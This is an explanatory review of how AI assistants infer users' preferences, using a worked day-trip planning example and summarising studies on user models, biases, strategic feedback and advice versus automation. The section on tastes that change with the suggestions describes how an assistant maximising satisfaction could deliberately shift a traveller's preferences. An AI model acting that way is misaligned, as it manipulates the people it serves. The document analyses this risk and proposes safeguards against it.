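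One of the failures shows the difference between describing an edit and inferring a goal. The model correctly recorded that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but not its length before or after, and later summaries did not get shorter. *DoubleAgents* (2025) uses a language model to describe each edit to a plan, together with the stage of the work. In its example, the user removes two people from a contact list and keeps others, including two faculty members. The description suggests a reason, but the assistant still has to work out whether the user wants faculty members or removed the two people for another reason.

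### Learning from computer activity

An assistant could also look beyond the plan to the traveller's messages, calendar and searches. These might show that the traveller has a small child with them, which no edit has revealed yet. This evidence is messy because people switch between tasks. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) describes a first step, separating a stream of screenshots, clicks and keystrokes into tasks even when the actions for one task are scattered.

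*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a user's activity on a computer into written statements with confidence scores. From a wedding invitation on the screen, the system might infer with full confidence that the user is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need to buy or rent a suit. In a test on the emails of 18 people, participants judged the statements to be 76% accurate overall and 100% accurate at the highest confidence. An assistant could ask the user about the less certain statements.

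Some systems instead predict what a user will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained a model on a month of phone use by 20 people, and 17.1% of its predictions matched the next actions well. But predicting what someone will do is different from knowing what they want. In one of the paper's examples, a person has snoozed an alarm three times and the model predicts a fourth snooze. That may well be right, but it doesn't show whether an assistant should help the person sleep or get up.

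*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to infer the reasons behind behaviour. The system describes what a person does on screen, looks for motives that connect the observations from each day, and then for motives that connect several days. One observation can support several motives. For instance, administrative work might suggest that someone takes on too much or that they are avoiding a harder task, depending on what else they were doing.

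To test whether this leads to better help, Zhao and colleagues recorded the screens of 12 people for at least four days. The system inferred motives from the first three days of recordings and found tasks to help with in those from the last day. For each of 35 tasks, participants rated two proposals based on the inferred motives and two based only on facts about the task, for a total of 140 ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

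| Average rating | Based on motives | Based on task facts |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses underlying needs | 4.60 | 3.84 |
| Immediately useful | 4.87 | 4.87 |

The difference in the first row was statistically significant. The proposals based on motives therefore seemed to serve deeper needs without becoming less useful for the task. However, these ratings are of the proposals, not the results. When the system tried to carry out a sample of the proposals, it completed 72%, and participants rated the quality of the work slightly below neutral on average.

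The inferred motives were sometimes wrong in ways that would matter to an optimisation assistant. The system detected that one participant's cooking with friends competed with his research and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but not that he should cook less. Another participant felt that the statements about her were skewed because the system had data only from her spring break. Similarly, a crowded work calendar might mean that a traveller likes full days or that they badly want an empty one.

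More screenshots may not settle which goal a user has. Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* that the same behaviour can serve different goals, so users need to be able to correct the system's inferences. Their tool, Tempo, infers long-term goals from a week of computer use and shows the activities behind each one. The 14 participants rated 80% of these goals as accurate.

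Before the week began, participants answered 12 questions about their lives, such as their roles and sources of stress. Without these answers, Tempo was about as accurate, but participants rated 73% of its goals as reflecting their priorities, compared with 87% when it had the answers. The answers also caused some errors. For example, one participant had to point out that she was not moving into software engineering. Users can rewrite an incorrect goal, and Tempo then keeps the new wording regardless of what later screenshots seem to show.

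## Where passive preference learning goes wrong

The assistant's 95% confidence that the traveller wants an unhurried day rests on the assumptions that the traveller knows how long the day will take, has considered all four options, and dropped the stop simply because they like the day better without it. Passive preference learning makes these assumptions. It fits preferences to choices or ratings as if these were plain reports of what the user wants, unaffected by the user's mistakes or plans, or by the assistant.

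### Mistakes read as preferences

Suppose the traveller wants to see as much as possible but wrongly thinks the draft runs until ten at night, so they drop a stop to make the day manageable. The softmax rule allows for mistakes, but dropping a stop is this traveller's worst option, so the rule gives it a probability of only 0.032.

The assistant can allow for the misjudgement by splitting the travellers who want to see a lot into two equal groups. One group judges the day correctly, while the other thinks it is too full and drops a stop with probability 0.6.

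| Kind of traveller | Prior | Probability of dropping a stop | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an unhurried day | 0.50 | 0.609 | 0.305 |
| Wants to see a lot, judges the day correctly | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Wants to see a lot, thinks the day is too full | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.150 |

The products add up to 0.463, so the probability that the traveller wants an unhurried day is 0.305 / 0.463 = 0.66, down from 0.95.

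More evidence of the same kind hardly helps. Suppose the traveller drops a stop from five similar drafts in a row. An assistant that ignores misjudgements would put the odds that the traveller wants an unhurried day at about 2.5 million to 1 in favour. If the assistant includes the third group, mistaken travellers, the probability rises only slightly, to 0.68, because they drop stops about as often as unhurried travellers do.

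The assistant could learn much more by pointing out that the original draft ended at five, then seeing whether the traveller puts the stop back. Suppose travellers who want to see a lot would put it back 90% of the time, and those who want an unhurried day would do so 10% of the time. The probability that the traveller wants an unhurried day then rises to 0.95 if the stop stays out and falls to 0.18 if it goes back in.

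### Goals and biases that fit the same behaviour

The assistant could only make this correction because it started with a guess about which mistakes travellers make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their biases, so the assistant could not have learned the mistakes that way.

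They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects the two. A traveller who always drops stops might therefore be any of these people:

- someone who wants an unhurried day and chooses well
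- someone who wants to see a lot and reliably picks the worst option
- someone who wants nothing in particular and drops stops out of habit.

All three would behave identically on every trip, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching more trips. This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, much of which an observer could remove by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different situations.

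Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second and third travellers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the second traveller is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes only two minus signs. The third may be simpler still, since a program that just lists what the person does doesn't need to separate goals from biases. They also argue, less formally, that any realistic account of human biases is complicated. A full account would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

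So the assistant needs some assumption that it cannot get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and note that people must share some of them, because we often agree about what other people want and where they go wrong. The 0.66 calculation includes travellers who misjudge the length of a day and leaves out travellers who reliably choose what they like least, which is a normative assumption few people would object to.

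Assumptions about how people decide can help an assistant infer a lot from their choices. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choices as the joint result of two mental systems, one of them deliberate. If people do choose like this, their choices from sets of two and three options are enough to identify the deliberate preference, but choices from pairs alone are not. To learn whether the traveller deliberately prefers the park to the museum, the assistant would also have to see how the odds of choosing one over the other change when a café is added to the list.

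### How accurate the user model has to be

No model of human mistakes will be exactly right, so it is also important to know how much its errors matter. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this with simulated people. They took the standard equation for the value of a long-term plan and changed one part at a time. For instance, reducing the weight on later rewards produces a short-sighted person, and inflating the chances of good outcomes produces an optimist. They then tried to infer each simulated person's goal, using either the correct model or the softmax rule.

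Treating a systematic bias as random noise could be worse than learning nothing. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. Under the softmax rule, this choice implies that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. An assistant could make the same error with a traveller who picks a mediocre café near the hotel without looking further.

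A rough model of the bias was often enough. Software that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than software that used the softmax rule. Even software that confused two forms of short-sightedness did better than software that ignored short-sightedness.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can reveal more than rational behaviour if the bias is modelled correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, drivers who planned well ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goal, so the software learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Drivers who planned only a short way ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour revealed about half of what there was to learn.

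Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a mathematical version of the hopeful result. Let θ\* be the numbers that describe the person's true goal and θ̂ the assistant's estimate of them. Then, under certain conditions,

E[‖θ̂ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's real behaviour differs from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c is a positive constant. Halving the error in the user model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the goal. The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but many common biases satisfy it.

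They also prove that when actions can vary continuously, a user model can be as close as you like to the truth and still lead to a badly wrong inferred goal. Their proof relies on an invented person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions the software observes, which is unlikely in practice. In their experiments, which included recordings of real people playing a Moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred goal.

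This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues, because the softmax rule is nearly right for a careless traveller but badly wrong for one who consistently overestimates how long things take. It also doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the proof assumes the correct user model would lead to a unique goal.

A practical remedy is to estimate the goal and the biases together, starting from reasonable assumptions about both. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game. Its model has one set of parameters for what a player values and another for short-sightedness, a tendency to repeat the last action, and random lapses. If a lapse would explain a choice as well as a preference would, the estimate of the preference stays uncertain. The three-group calculation for the day trip works the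 same way.

### Feedback that steers the assistant

People sometimes give false feedback on purpose. A traveller hoping for a palace might "like" a dull church because they expect the assistant to suggest other historic buildings next. *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) sorts user models into four levels by how much of this planning they allow for. The last column applies each level to the church.

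| Level | What the model assumes about the user | What a "like" for the church means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaves in a way the developer fixed in advance | Whatever the developer decided, for every traveller |
| 2 | Has a personal profile, and reacts to each item separately | This traveller likes the church |
| 3 | Plans ahead, but treats the system as unchanging | The church fits into this traveller's plan for the day |
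| 4 | Plans ahead, and expects the system to adapt | This traveller wants what the assistant will suggest next |

Most existing systems use level 1 or 2. In a passive user model (level 2), feedback depends only on the item in front of the user. In an active user model (level 4), the user predicts how the system will respond and chooses feedback accordingly.

Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, built both kinds for a word-guessing game. The system tries to find a secret word by asking whether other words are relevant to it, and the player answers yes or no. The passive model treats each answer as a noisy report on the word in the question. The active model assumes that players look one question ahead:

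P(answer) ∝ exp(β × expected relevance of the next word after that answer).

The current word's relevance is not in this formula because the system has already asked about it, and the answer can only affect what comes next.

The active model can learn more from a single answer. Suppose the only options are a beach and a museum, which have nothing in common. Under the passive model, a "no" to the beach reveals nothing about the museum, so the system has to ask about both, probably several times. Under the active model, the traveller said no in order to get the museum, so if they plan reliably, one answer is enough to show which they prefer.

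Ten students and researchers played the game with 20 words, each used once as the secret word. They played with two systems, one that used the passive model and one that combined the active and passive models. The combined system found relevant words faster, and its lead was statistically significant after 12 questions. The study was small, and the players were told to help the system find the word as quickly as possible, which gave them a good reason to plan.

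An active model, which assumes that users plan, can also do harm. In simulations, it did much worse than a passive model when users simply answered truthfully. A combined model guards against this by learning from the answers how to balance the two. For each kind of user, it did about as well as the model that fit them.

Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, tested whether people steer an optimiser when they can. Their 21 participants saw a curve on a screen and helped a Bayesian optimisation algorithm find its highest point. The algorithm had no access to the curve. It picked a position and requested the curve's height there, and the participant could give any answer. The screen also showed the algorithm's current estimate of the curve and the uncertainty in that estimate.

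The score was the true height of the best point the algorithm had tried so far, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants scored significantly higher than the same algorithm did with truthful answers, and their scores rose faster. Their answers averaged 19.7, with wide variation, on a scale where 0 is truthful and 100 is as false as the screen allowed.

False answers can help the algorithm find the highest peak. Suppose it has found a small hill and the highest peak is further to the left. A truthful answer can keep it searching around the small hill, while an exaggerated answer at the right point sends it left into unexplored territory. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best.

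Steering did not seem to require much technical knowledge. Nine participants said they knew Gaussian processes well, and their overall scores did not differ significantly from those of the other 12, although the nine may have reached good scores in fewer questions. Seeing the algorithm's estimate probably mattered more, since participants in a small pilot without that display were much worse at steering.

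Unlike travellers, the participants had the advantage of seeing where the highest point was. The score also left out the false heights the algorithm had recorded along the way. They are harmless if the software discards them after each task, but an assistant that keeps a profile would keep the dull church on record and suggest more like it on the next trip.

Steering can also backfire if people misunderstand the system. Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski simulated this in a paper for a workshop volume, *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Their simulated users chose the feedback that should bring the optimiser's best guess closest to the true optimum. This worked much better than answering truthfully when users understood the optimiser's starting assumptions, but could give poor results when they had those assumptions wrong. In a second test, users chose which items to label for a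 recommendation system. The system learned much more slowly when they labelled their favourites and items they only just disliked than when they labelled randomly chosen items, even though the first strategy seems sensible.

Besides using an active user model, the assistant can make itself easier to understand. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. Teachers tend to keep showing cards that obviously fit the rule and forget cards that would exclude other rules. The learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When the teacher seemed to be wrong about this, the learner told them which rule it had inferred and which alternative it had not yet excluded.

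In data from 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards after this feedback than when the learner only described its own uncertainty. They also rated the feedback as more useful, though they did not finish significantly faster or feel more confident. A travel assistant could similarly tell a traveller, "You seem to want fewer churches, but I can't tell whether you'd also like fewer palaces," so that the traveller doesn't need to pretend to like the church.

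### Options the user never considered

An honest and well-informed choice can still mislead an assistant that is wrong about which options the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

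In the worst case, a passive learner infers the opposite of the truth. In the day-trip example, suppose the traveller considers only whether to drop a stop already in the draft, and leaves the draft alone. They never open the menu for adding sights. An assistant that assumes they considered all four options raises its probability that they want an unhurried day from 0.5 to 0.61, as in the earlier calculation.

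In fact the traveller chose between dropping a stop and leaving the draft alone. With β = 0.5, someone who wants to see a lot leaves the draft alone 73% of the time when given that choice, and someone who wants an unhurried day does so 18% of the time. The correct probability that the traveller wants an unhurried day is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.73) = 0.20.

Errors of this kind are not always so harmful. Freedman and colleagues simulated several types, and in each type the median effect on the robot's performance was zero, usually because the robot's best plan stayed the same. In the most harmful type, the human and the robot each had options the other lacked, and only the robot knew about the best option. The worst cases of this type were about ten times as bad as those of the types with just one of these two problems.

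The simplest remedy is to record what was on the screen and treat options the user could not have seen as unavailable rather than rejected. The assistant still has to guess which of the visible options the user noticed. If the user does something the assistant believed impossible, Freedman and colleagues recommend that it revert to safe default behaviour, because it must be wrong about which options the user has.

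### Early errors that confirm themselves

The assistant decides much of what the user sees, so its beliefs influence the evidence it gets. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) states that a set of menus can distinguish two preferences only if those preferences lead to different choices from at least one menu.

Suppose an assistant thinks the two kinds of traveller are equally likely, and offers the park because it has the highest average utility. If travellers choose without errors, both kinds accept, since the park is worth +2 to one and +1 to the other. The assistant learns nothing about which kind it is serving, so it offers the park again on the next trip. The traveller accepts every suggestion, but one kind would have gained 4 from the museum and the other would have gained 3 from dropping a stop. Offering either of those changes once would have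 revealed which kind of traveller this was.

Chance can also mislead the assistant. Suppose it suggests whatever it expects the traveller to accept most often, and the traveller wants an unhurried day. Under the softmax rule with β = 0.5, the traveller accepts the park 62% of the time and dropping a stop 82% of the time. The assistant has a long record for the park but has never before offered to drop a stop. There is an 18% chance that the traveller declines this first offer.

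If the assistant began by assuming that the user was equally likely to accept or decline an offer to drop a stop, one refusal might lower its estimate of the chance of acceptance to a third. That is below 62%, so the assistant goes back to the park option and never offers to drop a stop again. The estimate stays wrong because the assistant collects no more evidence about it, and more data on parks would not correct it.

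Exploration prevents this. The upper-confidence-bound rule would eventually suggest dropping a stop again, because one refusal leaves a lot of uncertainty. A developer could also have the assistant choose a small share of its suggestions at random, which would provide evidence that does not depend on its current estimates. Both approaches give the user some worse suggestions. With either, the assistant should record "never offered" separately from "offered and declined".

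### Tastes that change with the suggestions

Suggestions can also change what a traveller wants. One traveller tries a day with three museums and learns that they love it. Another sees so many crowded plans that six sights in a day begins to look normal. Both might reject full days at first and accept them later, so their logs could look identical.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed that suggestions can shift opinions. About 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. Opinions about social media are not the same as tastes in holidays, and a survey straight after the task is weak evidence of lasting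 change. But the suggestions influenced participants even though they were free to ignore them, as users of an optimisation assistant are.

An assistant can have an incentive to cause such changes even if its developers only want satisfied users. Suppose a traveller wants an unhurried day, but would come to want busy days after two trips with an extra museum. Dropping a stop on each of 20 trips is worth 20 × 3 = 60 to them. Adding a museum to each trip is worth −3 on each of the first two trips and 4 on each of the other 18, for a total of 66. An assistant that maximises total satisfaction, as the traveller judges it at the time of each trip, would add the museums, even though they are worth −60 by the traveller's original goal.

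Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing users in ways the users may not want. They compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for when preferences can change, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

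There is no neutral way to choose which goal should count. Judging by the original goal would protect the traveller from the museum scheme, but it would also stop an assistant from introducing opera to someone who thinks they hate it but would later be very glad of the introduction. Judging by the later goal would mean approving any change that people end up happy with, however the assistant brought it about.

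Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an assistant manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes them towards situations where they choose badly by their own standards. For example, it might offer museum tickets late at night, when a tired traveller will agree to anything. But applying this definition requires knowing the person's goal and biases. The definition also judges choices by a fixed reward function, so it gives no guidance for when the goal itself changes.

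A modest precaution is to choose each suggestion for its value on the current trip, ignoring any effect on what the traveller will want later. In the 20-trip example, this removes the incentive to change the traveller's tastes deliberately, since an extra museum is a bad suggestion on the first trip. The assistant could still change them by accident. To detect this, a developer could start some travellers with busy days and similar travellers with relaxed days, then let all of them try both. If the travellers were only discovering their own tastes, the two groups should end up with similar preferences. If each group still prefers the kind of day it saw first, the assistant probably helped to create that preference.

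### When passive learning is good enough

Not every assistant needs an elaborate user model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Google Maps used data from 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

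Routes suit this approach unusually well. Many people travel the same roads often, so they know how long a journey takes and notice bad routes. Few would take a hillier route just to influence the software. Different drivers also try different routes, which gives evidence about the alternatives, though some were presumably following the app's earlier suggestions.

Passive learning is also reasonable when users have little idea how the assistant will respond, because they then find it hard to steer. A passive model may then be better than an active one, as Peltola and colleagues found with simulated users who answered truthfully. A passive model also needs less computation, because an active model has to simulate what the system would do after each possible answer, and the number of possibilities grows quickly if users plan several steps ahead.

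The same assistant can use passive learning for some decisions but not others. It could safely learn a traveller's walking speed from their phone, or their usual breakfast time from a week of mornings. The decision about the museum is harder to learn this way, because the traveller makes it once, in a city they don't know, from a list that the assistant wrote.

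## Choosing suggestions while the goal is uncertain

An assistant that doesn't know whether the traveller wants to see a lot or have an unhurried day still has to suggest something. The simplest rule is to suggest the change with the highest expected utility, which is its average utility under the two goals, weighted by how probable each goal is. If q is the probability that the traveller wants an unhurried day, the museum has an expected utility of

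4 × (1 − q) − 3 × q = 4 − 7q.

In the same way, the park is worth 2 − q, and dropping a stop is worth 5q − 2.

Suppose the traveller has dropped a stop from Saturday's plan and is working on a new draft for Sunday. The earlier utilities apply to the new draft. The table compares four assistants with different goal models. The last row uses the unrounded probability, 0.6585.

| Goal model | A: museum | B: park | C: drop a stop | Suggestion |
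|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: always fill the day (q = 0) | 4 | 2 | −2 | A |
| Even odds, ignoring Saturday (q = 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | B |
| Learns from Saturday with the softmax rule (q = 0.95) | −2.65 | 1.05 | 2.75 | C |
| Also allows for a misjudged day (q = 0.66) | −0.61 | 1.34 | 1.29 | B |

The museum is best when q is below one third, the park when q is between one third and two thirds, and dropping a stop when q is above two thirds. In the last row, q is only just below two thirds, so a slightly different guess about how often travellers misjudge a day would change the suggestion. The park and dropping a stop have almost the same expected utility there, but dropping a stop is riskier because it is worth 3 to one traveller and −2 to the other, while the park is worth at least 1 to either.

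All these figures are for a traveller who accepts the suggestion. If the traveller can recognise and reject bad suggestions, a risky suggestion does less harm, and the best choice may be different.

### Planning around the user's reaction

AI-assisted design, the framework that De Peuter and colleagues demonstrate with the day-trip example, takes the user's reaction into account. As the user works, the assistant infers the goal from their changes and uses its user model to predict how they would react to each suggestion. It presents a recommendation as a what-if scenario, so a traveller considering the Eiffel Tower sees the new route on the map along with the extra distance and cost.

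Many tools instead learn the goal first and then optimise for it. De Peuter and colleagues object that any error in the first step affects the whole design, whereas a user who stays involved can correct a misunderstanding at the next change. They also argue that a user model doesn't need the large data sets behind ordinary recommendation systems. Millions of people plan trips, but engineers design too few pedestrian suspension bridges to provide that much data.

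They simulated 200 pairs of travellers, with one traveller in each pair using the assistant. The assisted travellers improved their trips faster and had better ones after 100 rounds. This shows that advice can be better than no help, but not that it is better than letting software plan the trip. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) made that comparison in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, using a formal version of the framework, which they call AI-advised decision-making.

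### A user who chooses first and considers advice second

"Zero-shot" means the assistant has never seen this user solve this problem before. It starts without knowing two sets of numbers. The first, ω, describes the user's goal, such as which topics a traveller likes and how much they are willing to pay. The second, θ, describes their biases, which De Peuter and Kaski define broadly enough to include limited knowledge and a mistaken understanding of the problem.

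Given ω and θ, the user model predicts the user's next change in three steps:

1. The user picks the best change they can think of. The probability of picking change a is proportional to p(a) × exp(β₁ × Q(a)). Here Q(a) is the value the user sees in the change, including what it could lead to a few steps later, and p(a) is how likely they are to pick it before considering its value.
2. The user compares that change with the assistant's suggestion and chooses between the two by the softmax rule, with a second reliability parameter, β₂.
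3. In design problems, the user then compares the result with leaving the draft alone, in the same way.

Comparing two options is easier than finding the best of a hundred, so β₂ can be higher than β₁. β₂ was ten times as high as β₁ in the day-trip simulations.

The table applies this model to Sunday's draft, with β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 5, no initial leaning towards any option, and the earlier utilities as Q. It shows each traveller's resulting average utility.

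| Suggestion | Wants to see a lot | Wants an unhurried day | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 2.05 | 2.55 |
| A: add a large museum | 4.00 | 2.05 | 3.03 |
| B: add a park | 3.29 | 2.22 | 2.75 |
| C: drop a stop | 3.05 | 3.00 | 3.02 |

The park was the best suggestion at even odds when the traveller accepted everything, but here it is the worst of the three. Both travellers have usually thought of something better already, so they seldom need it. The museum is useless to the traveller who wants an unhurried day, but that traveller ignores it, and the other gains nearly a full point. An assistant can therefore make bolder suggestions to people who judge them well.

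### Separating the goal from a bias

After each response, the assistant applies Bayes' rule as before, but to every combination of goal and bias instead of to goals alone.

The suggestion affects how much a response reveals about the goal. If the traveller adds the park without any advice, that choice reveals almost nothing. But if the assistant suggests dropping a stop and the traveller adds the park anyway, the traveller probably wants to see a lot, because under this model someone who wanted an unhurried day would almost certainly have switched to the suggestion.

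Biases make such conclusions less certain. In the simulations, about half of the travellers had an anchoring bias, a reluctance to move far from the current design. They refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Suppose the museum is further away than that, and the assistant thinks that half of the travellers who want to see a lot have this bias. If the traveller ignores the museum, three explanations are possible:

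- They want an unhurried day. The prior probability is 0.5, and such a traveller would almost always ignore the museum.
- They want to see a lot and have the bias. The prior probability is 0.25, and they would always ignore it.
- They want to see a lot and don't have the bias. The prior probability is 0.25, and they would almost never ignore it.

The probability that the traveller wants an unhurried day is therefore 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. An assistant whose model of the traveller left out anchoring bias would be almost certain that they want one. The natural next step is to suggest a similar museum on the route, which the anchored traveller would accept.

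In the simulations, the assistant's inferences about the biases were 95% accurate after only two interactions. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases, because the assistant's developers had told it which bias to look for and what that bias does.

### Searching ahead for the best suggestion

The on-route museum would be a useful suggestion partly because of what the traveller's answer would reveal. To take this into account, De Peuter and Kaski adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It judges a move by simulating many ways the game could continue. Here, the moves are suggestions and the replies are the user's changes. Each simulation goes as follows:

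1. Draw one possible user, meaning a goal and a set of biases, from the assistant's current beliefs.
2. Choose a suggestion, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations and those that the search has rarely tried.
3. Use the user model to generate this user's response, and change the draft accordingly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed depth, and score the changes by the goal drawn in step 1.
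5. Include the score in the running average of every suggestion along the way.

When the simulations are finished, the assistant shows the real user the suggestion with the highest average.

The search accounts for the value of information, although none of its steps explicitly rewards it. Suppose the first suggestion is the museum. Most of the simulated users who ignore it want an unhurried day, so in that branch the search finds that dropping a stop is the best next suggestion. That good result raises the average for the museum suggestion. Information therefore counts only if it leads to a better suggestion later, whereas the upper-confidence-bound rule gives an uncertain option a bonus whether or not the assistant could use what it learned.

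The drawback is that planning takes a lot of computation. For the day trip, the assistant ran 750,000 simulations to plan each suggestion, even though it looked only two suggestions ahead. Each run of the experiment took about ten hours of processor time on average, so a planner for real travellers would have to be much faster.

### Advice against automation on a day trip

The simulated city had 100 sights, each with a location, price, visit length and some of 20 topics. A trip's value was the product of two scores. The first was the time spent at the sights, with each visit weighted by the share of the sight's topics that the traveller liked. An hour at a gallery with two topics, one of which the traveller liked, counted as 30 minutes. The second score fell as the total admission cost rose, dropping steeply around a limit that varied between travellers. Every trip started with no sights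 and could last up to 12 hours.

De Peuter and Kaski ran the experiment 75 times and compared advice with four alternatives:

- The traveller plans alone.
- The software watches the traveller plan for a while, infers the goal by inverse reinforcement learning, and then plans the trip itself.
- The software asks the traveller to compare pairs of trips, and then plans the trip itself.
- The software plans by default, but can hand control to the traveller for one step when it is unsure.

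Each traveller's effort was measured as the number of changes they made and questions they answered. From 18 of these interactions onwards, travellers who received advice had significantly better trips than those in any other group.

Advice was slower at first because the traveller had to add sights one at a time, while the automated planners could fill an empty day at once. A hybrid version, which could either give advice or change the plan itself, was ahead of all four alternatives from 8 interactions onward. It could also add a distant sight that an anchored traveller would have refused to consider. However, De Peuter and Kaski point out that the hybrid gives up some of the user's control and some of the safety of plain advice.

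They also tested an assistant that assumed no travellers had the bias and one that assumed all did, to find out whether inferring it was worthwhile. The assistant that inferred the bias did significantly better than both after 11 interactions. Before that, the bias made little difference, because the best early additions were attractive sights close to the route, which anchored travellers would accept anyway.

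De Peuter estimates that AI assistance saves about a third of the designer's effort in the simulated trip task, according to Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity*. He doesn't expect designers of handbags or cars to use such assistants, because building one costs too much for a single design. He sees more promise in drug design, where the chemistry stays the same across projects and researchers could reuse the system.

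### Advice against automation in a stockroom

Mistakes in trip planning are easy to correct, since a traveller can remove a bad sight before the day begins. De Peuter and Kaski also simulated a manager who decides how much of each of three products to make and cannot undo past decisions. Unsold goods cost money to store, and running out loses future customers. The assistant knew how demand varied but had to infer the products' profits and both costs.

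The manager's bias was optimism or pessimism about demand. The manager planned as if demand would be exactly

average demand + θ × standard deviation,

so a positive θ led to overproduction and a negative θ to empty shelves. There were 20 runs of 50 decisions each.

| Method | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Automation with the true goal | 187.6 |
| Advice | 185.5 |
| Advice with some automation | 175.0 |
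| Learning from the manager, then automation | 165.6 |
| Automation that can hand back control | 163.1 |
| Manager alone | 123.7 |

Advice performed almost as well as automation that knew the goal from the start. The assistant that learned by watching was third from the bottom of the results. Its best score was 165.6, when it took over after 10 decisions.

Advice achieved this by involving the manager in all 50 decisions. When little of the manager's time was available, it was best to automate straight away, using only general assumptions about likely costs and profits. From 19 decisions onwards, the hybrid did best until plain advice overtook it at the end. The best approach therefore depends on how much the manager's time is worth, which the reward did not include.

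Inferring the bias helped here too, but less. The assistant that inferred it scored 185.5, while assistants that assumed every manager was optimistic, unbiased or pessimistic scored 179.9, 175.5 and 173.3 respectively. Its advantage over each of them was small but statistically significant.

### Bad advice and who filters it out

De Peuter and Kaski think advice did better in the day-trip experiment more because users reject bad suggestions than because the assistant learned more about the goal. The assistant did learn slightly more when giving advice, but they consider the difference too small to explain the results. If an automated planner wrongly infers that a traveller loves churches, it fills the day with churches. If an assistant that only gives advice makes the same wrong inference and suggests a church, the traveller can ignore the suggestion, and the plan is no worse.

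However, the simulation's design largely guaranteed this result. The simulated travellers judged suggestions ten times more precisely than they made their own choices, and the assistant's user model had the same form as the model used to simulate them. The experiment therefore shows how well advice can work for people who recognise bad suggestions, but it did not test whether real people recognise them.

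A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the two goals are equally likely, and the traveller leaves the draft alone unless the assistant suggests something. The traveller accepts every good suggestion and accepts a bad one with probability r. The museum is then worth

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 × r = 2 − 1.5r,

and the park is always worth 1.5. The museum is the better suggestion only if r is below one third.

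*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) measured how readily people follow an unreliable assistant. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and a model that had always been right was no more persuasive, at 38%.

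The museum would be worth about 1.7 if r were 0.21, making it the better suggestion, but only about 1.3 if r were 0.48, in which case the assistant should suggest the park. These rates are only a rough guide to travel planning, because people may know their own tastes better than they know physics. The models also gave arguments, which persuaded people far more than a hint alone did, and a suggestion on a map is closer to a hint. But travellers usually get no feedback until the trip itself, and people did worst when they had no feedback.

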